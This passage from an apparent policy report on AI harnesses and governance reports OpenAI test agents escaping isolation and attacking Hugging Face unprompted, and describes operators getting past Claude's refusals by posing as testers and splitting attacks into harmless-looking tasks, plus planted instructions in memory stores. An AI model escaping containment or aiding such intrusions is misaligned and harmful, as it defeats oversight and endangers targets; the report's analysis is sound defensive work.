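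Stored text could also spread unwanted goals between copies of a model, a possibility that *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* raises for shared memory banks. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* criticizes companies' risk reports, apart from Anthropic's on Claude Mythos, for not explicitly discussing this kind of spread after release. A test that begins with an empty memory wouldn't detect such spread.

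Still, Barez's argument applies less strongly to memory than to changing weights. An evaluator could allow for an average gain of two or three points with a modest safety margin. The Hermes results suggest that gains large enough to invalidate an evaluation come from practising a narrow set of tasks, and evaluators can have an agent practise the few tasks that worry them most. But they can't reproduce what an agent learns from months of work on one company's systems, and Barez's remedy of deleting the harmful text works only for someone who controls the memory store.

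### What keeps stored experience from spreading

Much of what an agent stores is useless to anyone else. For example, Helwig's warnings about existing components make sense only inside his program. Procedures transfer better. *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) took procedures an agent had learned while working for one user and gave them to an agent serving another user, whose tasks were largely different. The second agent performed moderately better as a result.

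Private data gives people another reason not to share a store. Pacchiardi and colleagues give a customer's billing record and the key to an online service as examples of remembered facts. A store may contain data like this, which someone would have to remove before publishing it. A company can avoid the problem by sharing the store only among its own staff, but then outsiders won't know what its agents have learned.

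Entries also go out of date. Helwig's rules give running code priority over anything in memory, and the agent must check that a function named in an old note still exists before relying on it. A stranger who copied the notes would find this harder to check, because they might not have access to the program the notes describe.

Finally, an attacker can plant text, as some did on ClawHub. *Agent Skill Security* (Badhe and Tiwari, 2026) warns that planted text may also arrive in an update, after people have come to trust a skill. In a memory store, a planted instruction could return to the context session after session. A careful developer can read a stranger's skill before installing it, but hardly anyone would read a memory store of 19,065 passages.

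## A cyber espionage campaign built from a hosted model and common tools

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that someone had used Claude to break into companies and government agencies. They had combined it with a harness, a set of MCP servers and a store of notes, which are all ordinary parts of an agent. Anthropic made the case public that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025).

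Anthropic has high confidence that the attackers, whom it calls GTG-1002, were a group sponsored by the Chinese state. A spokesman for China's foreign ministry said China does not support hacking. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

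### Who did what

The human operators chose the targets and had built a harness around Claude Code, which is itself a harness. Their harness divided an attack into small jobs, gave the jobs to several copies of Claude, collected the results and tracked each attack's progress. MCP servers connected Claude to a web browser and to security programs such as network scanners and password crackers. Most of these programs were free and open source, and professionals use the same kinds of program to test networks with the owner's permission. Claude also kept notes in text files, much as *Planning with Files* tells an agent to do, so that work could resume after an interruption or pass to another operator.

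Claude surveyed the targets' networks, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and sorted the stolen data by its value as intelligence. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In its shorter account of the case, the company says people had to make perhaps four to six critical decisions in each campaign, such as whether to move from surveying a network to breaking into it, and which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings.

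The 80% to 90% figure for the AI's share of the work seems to cover only running the attacks, not building the harness, so humans probably did a larger share of the whole operation. But the group had to build the harness only once, and anyone who obtained a copy would not have to build it at all.

Nobody has measured how much the add-ons contributed. That would take a comparison with Claude alone, or with the same operators using the same programs by hand. Anthropic says the group's development work went into connecting existing tools rather than inventing new ones, and concludes that such capabilities could spread quickly. That is plausible, but the model also mattered a great deal. Claude wrote attack code itself, and Anthropic lists better general intelligence and programming among the advances that made the campaign possible. Auto-GPT already had a loop and some tools in 2023, but its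 models' mistakes ruined most long jobs.

### What gave the group away

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse this kind of work. The operators got round the training by claiming to work for security firms that were testing defences, and by splitting the work into tasks that looked harmless individually. A safeguard that assessed each request separately would have had little evidence of an attack. Anthropic says the sustained activity eventually led to the group's detection. At its peak, the group made thousands of requests, often several per second, a rate no human team could match.

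The company spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign. It banned accounts as it identified them, notified the affected organisations and coordinated with the authorities. Afterwards it improved the automatic classifiers for detecting cyber misuse.

The bans cut those accounts off from Claude, but the group still had its harness, its tools and whatever notes it had saved. It had also apparently given other teams its access to some networks. Anthropic can see only how people use its own models, so it could not tell whether the group later connected the harness to a competitor's model.

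Few others could have noticed the campaign. The targets could have spotted the intruders, but the developers of a free network scanner don't know who runs it or why. A registry that screened out malicious skills would have had no reason to reject the scanner, which does exactly what its description says.

### Doubts about the report

Security researchers quickly questioned Anthropic's account. In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), Dan Tentler, the founder of a security company, refuses to believe that attackers can get so much more out of these models than everyone else. He asks why a model would give attackers what they want 90% of the time when other users get "ass-kissing, stonewalling, and acid trips."

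Part of the answer is that the 90% measures Claude's share of the work, including work that failed. According to Anthropic, Claude's reports included passwords that didn't work and public information presented as important discoveries, so the operators had to check everything. Claude seems to have done most of the work in the campaign and still failed against most of the targets.

The low success rate was another reason for doubt. Ars Technica asked what use the automation was if so few attacks succeeded, and whether people working in the usual way would have done better. Nobody knows, but if each stage takes an operator only a few minutes, the group can tolerate many failures.

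Other researchers compared the campaign to Metasploit, a hacking toolkit that has been useful for decades without making attacks much more severe. Kevin Beaumont, an independent researcher, said the attackers "aren't inventing something new here," and Anthropic had said much the same about the attackers' tools. This partly helps defenders, who already know how to detect those tools. But it also means other groups can copy the method sooner, because they don't need to invent anything.

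A more serious weakness is that outsiders can't check the account, because Anthropic did not publish the specific techniques and tools. The day after publication, Anthropic corrected its claim that the attackers made thousands of requests per second, but it left the 80% to 90% figure unchanged. In December, Logan Graham, head of the company's Frontier Red Team, discussed the attacks before two US House subcommittees, according to IAPP's *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing*.

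The doubters also thought that AI could not yet automate a long chain of tasks with so little human help. In the summer of 2026, however, OpenAI's agents escaped their isolation during an internal test with reduced safeguards and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to attack it. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, writes that the agents combined previously unknown flaws with leaked login details. The incident doesn't confirm Anthropic's figures for 2025, but it shows that agents can now carry out such a chain.

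### Big Sleep and its successors

Defenders can also combine a model with ordinary tools. In 2024 Google built Big Sleep, which gave a language model a code browser for reading a program's source and a debugger for running the program, inspecting its behavior and testing suspected flaws. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe Big Sleep as the first language-model agent to discover a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maintainers don't yet know about. They add that many outside teams have since built systems that find flaws automatically, so a defender doesn't have to be a model developer.

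By late 2026 public agencies were using such systems on software that people rely on. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* describes a review of 27 software projects by the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and its emergency response team, CERT-EU. The agencies used several leading models and add-ons such as OpenAI's security plug-in for Codex. The projects' maintainers assessed 88 of the possible flaws found and confirmed 95% of them.

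CERT Polska, Poland's computer emergency response team, used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in the software on MikroTik's routers. Its researchers directed the work and tested the findings on real devices. MikroTik released fixes, and CERT Polska confirmed that they blocked attacks it had already observed on these devices. These examples come from OpenAI, which has an interest in choosing favorable ones, but the maintainers who confirmed the flaws had no obvious reason to exaggerate.

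### The same campaign without a provider

If GTG-1002 had run an open-weight model on its own computers, Anthropic would have seen no requests, so its classifiers could not have flagged the attack, and it would have had no accounts to close. The operators might not have needed their story about security firms, because people who have a model's weights can fine-tune it until it stops refusing.

The targets would then have had to detect the attack themselves, unless the group rented its computers from a cloud company that monitored their use. They might have caught the intruders without learning that an AI had done most of the work. In that case, other organisations would have had no public report to learn from.

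To get this privacy, the group would have had to use a weaker model, which would probably have made up more passwords and needed more checking. The group would also have needed the hardware to run a large model, which a state-sponsored group can probably afford.

Open-weight models don't stay behind for long. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that they were about four months behind the best models overall. In July the UK AI Security Institute estimated that two leading Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. If a similar delay applied to the Claude model the group was using in September 2025, open-weight models would have caught up with it by about April 2026. Since then, anyone with a similar harness could probably have run such a campaign with no provider able to stop it.

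OpenAI's *Defense Factory* goes further, saying that agents can already use open-weight models to carry out long cyber operations. OpenAI competes with the companies that release these models, so it has a reason to stress the danger, but the independent estimates of the delay are consistent with its claim.

It is less clear how much harm would follow. An essay in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology argues that most cybercriminals use simple methods and that their main obstacle is turning a break-in into money. If so, a better harness would increase ordinary crime less than one might fear. But this argument hardly applies to a group like GTG-1002, which sought information rather than money.

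### How an add-on shortens the delay

An estimate such as four months applies to models tested with a particular harness, so a better add-on can bring an open-weight model to a given level sooner.

Suppose the best hosted model solves 60% of a set of tasks in January, while open-weight models solve 48% and improve by 3 points a month. The open-weight models will reach 60% in May. If somebody publishes a harness that adds 6 points, equal to two months of progress, they will reach 60% in March instead.

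The hosted models may gain 6 points from the same harness, which would keep their lead the same. Even then, a hospital with an unfixed flaw has two months less to fix it, because attackers will be able to exploit it in March instead of May.

Real gains can be this large. GPT-5.4 wrote a harness for itself. When DeepSeek's V4 Flash used that harness on command-line jobs, its score rose more than halfway to GPT-5.4's score with the original harness, though those jobs weren't attacks.

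A harness can also make a model work longer on each task. Goemans and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's Gemini 3, generally the better model, on several prominent tests by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Long attempts are especially useful when the model can check its own answer, as it often can in hacking, because it can tell whether it got into the system.

Goemans and colleagues also point out that stronger models may gain more from complicated harnesses than weaker ones do. In that case, a new harness would widen the gap between hosted and open-weight models. But if open-weight models gain anything from it, they could still reach a dangerous level sooner.

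### Using the delay to prepare

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argued in 2025 that society should use the time between a dangerous capability's first appearance and its wide availability to prepare defences. She calls this time an "adaptation buffer". At first, only a few well-funded developers can build a model with the capability. As the cost falls and others catch up, keeping it from everyone else becomes harder and more intrusive. But the first appearance serves as a warning, and governments and companies can spend the following months making the capability less harmful.

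Her argument holds even if nobody stops add-ons from spreading, which is a great advantage because they are so easy to copy, but it does require somebody to notice when an ability first appears. A laboratory that tests a new model with a basic harness may conclude that the ability is still some way off when an outside developer with a better harness already has it. The public would then learn of the ability late and have less time to prepare than the usual delay suggests.

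OpenAI makes a similar argument about hacking in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a policy paper from October 2026. It says the world is in a "defender's window", a brief period in which defenders have better AI than most attackers. OpenAI argues that defenders have this advantage because they can let an agent read their own source code, and because they can use the best hosted models while attackers make do with open-weight ones. The paper's chart of the window is only an illustration, so a government can't use it to estimate how many months remain.

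OpenAI wants governments to give defenders advanced AI, help them modernise old systems and strengthen public institutions. It also wants the law to require developers of leading models, services that run models, companies that build products on them, and users to secure the systems they each control. This division suits add-ons fairly well, because whoever combines a model with a harness would be responsible for the result. It would do little to stop attackers who ignore the law, so the proposal depends heavily on better defences.

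The paper's advice also suits OpenAI commercially, since the company sells the models it wants defenders to use. But more than 100 organisations, including its competitors Anthropic and Google, joined OpenAI in calling for a global surge in defensive work by signing its open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*.

### Whether defenders can patch in time

A few months is very little time to fix the world's software. Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone writes a fix, the maintainers accept it and users install it. Patch the Planet, a project that OpenAI announced in June 2026 and runs with the security company Trail of Bits, gives some idea of where the delays arise. Exame's *OpenAI acelera busca por falhas, mas correções viram gargalo da defesa* (2026) reports the figures for 25 October:

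| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Findings, in 68 open-source projects | 1,995 |
| Findings still waiting for a fix | 1,316 |
| Fixes written | 679 |
| Fixes that maintainers had accepted | 466 |

About four months after the announcement, fewer than a quarter of the findings had led to an accepted fix. Some findings were probably recent and others may have been minor, so the backlog isn't a count of dangerous vulnerabilities. Even an accepted fix protects a computer only once its owner installs it.

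It is also reasonable to be cautious about new fixes. In a review of its own process, Trail of Bits examined more than 130 accepted changes and found 21 cases where something that used to work had stopped working or got worse. The company said none of them weakened a security protection. Still, an administrator who has seen an update break a hospital's booking system will want to test the next one before installing it.

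The usual reply is that defenders get the same add-ons as attackers. Brockman advises security teams to give an agent community-written skills for reviewing code and finding similar flaws, then to write their own skills about their company's systems. When he had ChatGPT examine his personal website, it found 13 problems in about 15 minutes and spent an hour fixing them.

That is a fair answer for a small website whose owner can approve every change, and it works reasonably well for a large company that runs its own software and can install a fix the same day. OpenAI put more than 250 people to work on finding and fixing flaws in its own systems, as urgently as if it were responding to a real attack. Most organisations can't do that, and the add-ons mainly speed up finding flaws and writing fixes. They do less for a volunteer maintainer with hundreds of reports to read, or for the owner of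 an old router who doesn't know that a fix exists, and an attacker can act before either of them does.

Defenders may also lack a good enough model to run the add-ons on. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face defended itself with open-weight models because it couldn't get access to a leading model that was capable enough, according to a technology executive interviewed in Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses*. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI had begun releasing its cyber capabilities only to defenders it trusted. Such a restriction keeps the best hosted models from attackers for a while, but it can also keep them from a victim who hasn't applied for access in time.

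OpenAI has since promised $1 billion in subsidised access for essential services and organisations with little money. The offer lasts six months, about as long as open-weight models take to catch up on cyber tasks. Recipients will still need staff with time to test and install the fixes.

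## How EU and US state laws treat an upgrade added after training

Breaking into a hospital's computers is a crime almost everywhere, whatever software the intruder uses. Recent AI laws are meant to address the danger earlier, by giving duties to the people who make and sell the technology. Many of these duties depend on how much computing power was used to train a model, so they are hard to apply to a harness, whose author doesn't train anything.

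Suppose a volunteer in Lisbon spends $5,000, mostly on calls to AI models, to build a harness that lets an open-weight model break into company networks. She publishes it for free. A firm in Singapore combines the harness with the model and sells the package in Europe and the United States to companies that want to test their own defences. One customer uses it to attack a hospital.

The model's developer trained it with 3 × 10^25 operations (basic arithmetic steps). This is above the EU's main threshold but below the American ones.

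### Models and systems in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models and AI systems. A general-purpose model can do a wide range of tasks competently and be built into many products. It becomes an AI system when someone adds components such as a user interface. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and counts as a system, so both sets of rules can apply to it.

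The EU's rules for models apply to the provider, meaning whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) generally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The provider of a general-purpose model must document it, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

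The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is among the most capable and therefore poses "systemic risk", meaning it could do serious harm on a large scale. Its provider must also notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

The threshold only creates a presumption. A provider above it can try to show that its model isn't among the most advanced, and the Commission can designate a model below it. The Commission says that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive when it makes this decision, so a harness that revealed a new ability might lead it to designate the model. The new duties would then fall on the model's developer, not on the author of the harness.

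Designation also depends on a comparison with the most advanced models, and this standard will rise over time, according to the guidelines. An open-weight model that matches last year's best models may be just as dangerous as they were but might no longer qualify.

Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence need not keep the technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model or, if they are outside the EU, appoint a representative there. They still need the copyright policy and the summary of training data. To qualify for these exemptions, they must not charge for the model, though they may sell optional plug-ins that extend it.

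None of these exemptions applies to a model with systemic risk, so the developer in the example must meet all the duties. If the developer had used 5 × 10^24 operations, the Act would have required little more than the copyright policy and the summary, unless the Commission designated the model as having systemic risk.

### The one-third test

The EU AI Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version. The European Commission's guidelines say this happens only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

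For the model in the example, a third is 10^25 operations. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, she uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for other general-purpose models.

The volunteer used no training compute, so her share is zero. The computing power a harness uses when it runs doesn't count either, because it doesn't train the model. A user could therefore run the model a thousand times on each task without getting closer to the threshold.

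Even if she had spent her whole $5,000 budget on training, she would have fallen far short of the 33% of the original training compute that the test requires. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the compute used to train GPT-4 cost roughly $50 million, so $5,000 would have bought 0.01% of it. Computing has become cheaper since, but not by a factor of thousands.

Adapters involve training, but usually fall far below the threshold too. In the same researchers' survey, the extra training typically cost less than 1% of what the original run did.

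The European Commission says in its guidelines that few modifications may currently meet the test, which it calls "primarily forward-looking". The Commission's *General FAQ* presents the high threshold as a way to let most developers build on existing models without excessive paperwork. A developer who crosses it generally has to document only the modification, but also takes on the systemic-risk duties if the original model posed systemic risk.

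The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act, so a court could ignore the calculation and ask directly whether the harness changed the model's capabilities. An argument that it did would probably fail, because the volunteer added a component around the model without changing the model itself, and the Act treats the combination as a system.

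Still, the Commission's reason for giving duties to a major modifier applies to her too. Its guidelines say the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a modification will change the systemic risk, and the developer of an open-weight model may find it just as hard to foresee what a stranger's harness will do.

### What the model's developer owes

Under the Act, the developer is therefore the only person in the example who has to consider what the model could do with a harness. The guidelines require providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk continuously, from the start of the main training run until people stop using the model. Later versions that the same provider makes from the same training run count as the same model.

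Under this broad definition, a product with a new name and new abilities may legally count as an old model. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into line with the Act. The European Commission acknowledges, in its answers to common questions, that this delay may also cover a model released now if it descends from one of those older training runs.

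Providers can show that they comply by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code's safety chapter as the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their most advanced models. The Commission points to several passages about autonomy and the use of models as agents. The most relevant one for add-ons is in the appendix on evaluation, where the code asks developers to elicit a model's abilities well, including with harnesses and tools like those people would use in practice.

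A developer who did this thoroughly might have found the hacking ability before releasing the weights. The requirement is probably the most useful EU provision for dealing with add-ons, because it makes one well-funded company anticipate what thousands of outsiders might build. But nobody can test a model with a harness that doesn't exist yet. If the volunteer publishes hers a year after the release, the developer can reassess the risk but can't add a safeguard to copies that people have already downloaded.

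The Commission has the same difficulty. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a provider to recall a model. A recall could end official distribution, but it wouldn't delete the copy on the Singapore firm's computers.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal questions to providers later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some questions concerned independent evaluations and how providers monitor models after release.

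By November the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they had changed their risk assessments after recent safety incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which civil society groups and researchers urged the EU to develop the ability to check such answers itself. They pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on compute and test results that providers report themselves.

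### The firm that sells the product

The Singapore firm combines the model and the harness into a system and sells it in the EU, which makes the firm the system's provider. Its duties depend mainly on the system's intended use. The Act bans a few practices and puts heavy duties on high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, credit scoring, education and law enforcement. Some other systems have to meet transparency rules. The rest have no duties under the Act. When the Commission proposed the law, it estimated that this last group would make up 85% of AI systems.

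A product for testing a company's own defences doesn't obviously belong to any of the high-risk areas. If it falls outside them, the firm may only have to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI. National authorities enforce the rules for most such systems, because the AI Office mainly supervises systems whose provider also made the model.

The result would be different if the model's developer had clearly refused to let anyone distribute or use the model in the EU. Under the guidelines, a firm that then builds the model into a product and sells it there becomes the model's provider. The Singapore firm would take on all the duties for a model with systemic risk, even though it had trained nothing. This seems to be the only way someone who only assembles a product can acquire those duties under the EU rules.

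Add-ons matter more for high-risk systems, because a company that substantially modifies such a system may need a new assessment of whether it meets the Act's requirements. It is hard to tell when an agent that keeps writing its own skills has been substantially modified. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the Act's requirements if nobody can trace how its behaviour is drifting. The paper recommends that providers begin by listing all of the agent's external actions, data flows and connected systems, and the people it affects.

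These duties aren't in force yet. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that a July amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. High-risk systems on the market by then will generally fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. An upgrade could therefore bring an old system under the law, which might lead a cautious company to put off improving its product.

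The same amendment shows that legislators can regulate what a system does without counting operations. Since 2 December 2026, it has banned the sale and use in the EU of AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that on the first day of the ban, the Commission asked Google and Apple what their app stores were doing about such apps. The Commission made that request under a different law, the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms.

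A similar ban on hacking harnesses would be harder to write because security professionals need programs that break into networks, while apps that undress people in photographs have almost no legitimate use.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that the count includes operations used in later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (a form of training by trial and reward) and other material modifications. If a company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and then spends 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the law applies.

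A harness adds nothing to this total, and building one doesn't make someone a frontier developer. The California Legislature's *SB 53* defines a frontier developer as someone who trains such a model, or starts to, with that much computing power. An outsider who fine-tunes a large open-weight model on a small budget therefore isn't a frontier developer either.

The heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists cyberattacks without meaningful human intervention among those risks, so a company that takes the duty seriously has reason to test its models with good harnesses. Developers must also report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone could die, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts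 RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives the same threshold of 10^26 operations and says the law covers models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. A customer who ran the product in Manhattan could therefore bring a large enough model under the law, but the duties would still fall on the model's developer. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains that a frontier developer is a person who has trained a frontier model.

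New York originally defined large developers by how much they spent on compute. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that lawmakers replaced this with a revenue test. A small company that spends heavily on one powerful model therefore no longer counts as a large developer, although its model may be just as useful to the volunteer as one from a rich company.

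If Illinois' SB 315 also defines developers by whether they trained a large model, the volunteer would have no duties under it either.

Nobody in the example has a duty under the California or New York law, because the model's training took 3 × 10^25 operations, less than a third of the threshold. The position under the two states' laws and the EU's AI Act is as follows:

| Person | EU AI Act | California and New York |
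|---|---|---|
| The model's developer | Test the model, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents | Nothing; above 10^26 operations, transparency duties, with more if revenue exceeds $500 million |
| The volunteer | Nothing | Nothing |
| The site that hosts the harness | Nothing | Nothing |
| The Singapore firm | Probably only to tell people that they are dealing with an AI | Nothing |
| The customer who attacks the hospital | Nothing that bears on the attack | Nothing |

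The site has no duties because the guidelines treat the person who uploads a model to a repository as the model's provider, not the company that runs the repository, and a harness isn't a model anyway. The Act requires some companies that supply components for high-risk systems to help the system's provider comply, but Article 25 exempts people who publish tools and components under a free and open-source licence.

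The gap would be widest if the model had taken less than 10^25 operations to train. Unless the Commission designated the model, neither its developer nor anyone else would then have a duty to check whether it could hack.

### The argument over compute thresholds

The case for compute thresholds is mostly practical. The Commission's guidelines call training compute "an imperfect proxy" for capability but note that it combines model size and the amount of training data in one number. Providers can estimate that number before training begins, and the Commission accepts an error of up to 30%. A capability test can't be run until there is a model to test, and its result depends on the tester's skill.

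Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that compute is currently the best measure for deciding which models to examine more closely, because it tends to rise with capability and risk and outsiders can verify it. They recommend it only as a first filter. Evaluations should then determine what precautions a developer takes.

Thresholds also exempt people who couldn't afford to comply. If the volunteer had to prove her harness safe, she might have to test it for several dangerous abilities on several models, which could easily cost more than the $5,000 she spent building it. Most add-on developers would be testing something harmless. Stein counted 177,436 public MCP tools in February 2026, and no regulator could read a safety report for each one.

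Hooker (2024) takes the opposite view in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so thresholds as governments currently use them will probably fail to reduce risk. Developers keep finding ways to get more from a model without a larger training run.

The survey by Davidson and colleagues measures improvements from add-ons as compute-equivalent gains. Suppose a developer trains an open-weight model with 3 × 10^24 operations, and somebody publishes an add-on with a gain of 10 on hacking tasks. On those tasks the model now performs like one trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, which the EU would presume to pose systemic risk. But the presumption doesn't apply to the upgraded model, because its training compute hasn't changed.

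The Act allows the Commission to respond by lowering the threshold or by adding benchmarks and other indicators. A lower threshold would cover more models, most of them harmless, and still wouldn't give the author of a harness any duties. New benchmarks and indicators would help more, provided that evaluators ran them with good add-ons.

Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, propose a compromise test for people who modify models, combining a compute threshold with an examination of whether the change creates or increases a risk. An adapter that removed a model's refusals to help with attacks could take little enough compute to stay under the threshold and still fail the risk examination. Extending the test to harnesses would be a bigger step, because far more people write harnesses and skills than train adapters.

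Hooker is right about what thresholds miss, but this is a stronger reason to supplement them than to abandon them. Regulators can reasonably use a threshold to decide which developers must test their models, but it can't show that a model is still safe a year later, so developers need to test with strong harnesses and repeat the tests as add-ons improve. The EU rules already come close to this for models above 10^25 operations. Below that level, public bodies could test the most widely used open-weight models without asking every add-on author to test.

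### What liability law could add

Liability law makes someone pay for harm after it happens. It doesn't usually depend on training compute, so it could apply to people the AI laws don't cover.

The customer who attacked the hospital is the easiest case in principle, because he committed a crime and would owe damages. But the hospital has to find him first, and if he is abroad or works for a government, it may never recover anything.

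The Singapore firm is a more promising target because it has a name, a bank account and a list of customers. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. A company that builds free software into something it sells can be liable for defects in that software, even if a volunteer wrote it. The firm therefore has a reason to examine the harness before packaging it.

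But a product that breaks into networks exactly as advertised may not be defective. Injured patients would have to argue that people were entitled to expect a safer design, perhaps one that made customers prove they owned the network they were testing. The directive compensates only individuals, so the hospital would have to sue under other law, for example by claiming that the firm was negligent in choosing or checking its customers.

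Hacker and Holweg argue that someone who substantially modifies a model should count as its manufacturer under the directive. They want the same test to decide who is the provider under the AI Act, so that one person has both the regulatory duties and the liability. A company that fine-tunes a model would then have a much clearer legal position. The change would matter less for the Singapore firm, which is already the manufacturer of the product it sells.

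The model's developer and its business customers can divide some of these costs by contract. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) recommends this where the division of duties under the AI Act is unclear. A contract works best when the developer knows who is using the model and can refuse to supply them, but a developer that releases open weights may never learn that the Singapore firm exists.

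The volunteer is the hardest person to hold liable. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Someone could still sue her for negligence under national law, but would probably have to show that she should have foreseen the attack and that her harness made a difference to it. Such a claim is harder to win when the attack was another person's deliberate crime. The original RAISE bill would have set a similar hurdle for developers. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of what they did.

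There are good reasons to be lenient with her. Many defenders depend on free security tools, whose developers might stop publishing them if they had to pay for every misuse. A court might reasonably be less lenient if she had advertised the harness to criminals or knowingly helped with a particular attack.

Even a successful claim against her might recover very little, since someone who built the harness for $5,000 probably couldn't pay for a hospital's losses. If the attacker had downloaded the harness directly from her page, there would also have been no firm to sue.

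## Google DeepMind and GovAI's proposal to monitor and govern more than the model

A lawsuit over the hospital attack would come after the damage. In their June 2026 position paper, Goemans and colleagues ask how companies and governments could notice a dangerous upgrade sooner and respond to it. Nine of the eleven authors work at Google DeepMind and two at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation.

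Most AI governance concentrates on the model. A developer tests it for dangerous abilities, adds safeguards and releases it. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that this suited regulators because, when progress came from ever larger training runs, they could find the companies responsible by tracking scarce computing power and energy. Goemans and colleagues think model governance is still necessary but works less well as more progress comes from elsewhere.

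### Gains that need no better model

They call this other progress "non-model gains" and describe three sources. *Inference gain* comes from using more computation each time someone runs a model. One such technique let a Qwen model with 4 billion weights match o3-mini, a larger reasoning model from OpenAI.

*Systems gain* comes from tools, prompts, harnesses and fine-tuning for a narrow purpose, so most add-ons fall into this category. Goemans and colleagues think the great majority of products built on AI models do not extend what AI can do, but they worry about the few that do. Many systems combine both kinds of gain, as Land's puzzle solver did.

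*Asset gain* comes from combining a model with something few people have, such as a list of undisclosed software flaws, unpublished data on pathogens or a government's weapons expertise. The model's developer usually can't test for this because it doesn't have the asset. But the owners guard these assets, so asset gain is much less likely to spread to strangers.

### Where testing before release falls short

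The paper lists three ways governance centred on the model can fail. Developers may not find out what other people will get their model to do. They may find a dangerous ability but be unable to make it safe, for instance because an attacker's harness splits a break-in into requests that look harmless. Or the harm from missing an ability may grow. Underestimating a model by ten points on a hacking test does little harm if the model still can't break into anything, but a great deal if those ten points are enough for an attacker to succeed.

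Goemans and colleagues focus on a developer's failure to find out what its model can do, which harnesses make more likely because of how they spread. A company can keep a proprietary model's weights on its own servers, and a competitor who wants an equivalent has to pay for a training run. Building a complicated harness also takes skill and money, but once people know the method, it "proliferates freely". Adi needed only Ji's essay to write *Planning with Files*. The developer therefore has to anticipate what thousands of strangers might build, any one of whom could find something it missed.

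A copied harness doesn't help every model equally. *DCAS* (2026) tested command-line agents in several harnesses and found that every fine-tuned model did worse in at least one harness it hadn't trained with. It recommends that developers publish scores for more than one harness, because a score from the harness a model trained with makes it look more capable than it is in others. A safety evaluator worries about the opposite, that an untested harness would give a higher score.

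Companies' own policies can be vague about how they account for improvements made after training. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded such policies partly on this and gave one of them 25%. That policy acknowledged that automated AI research might produce more of these improvements, but gave little detail on how the company's tests allowed for them.

### Who would do the work

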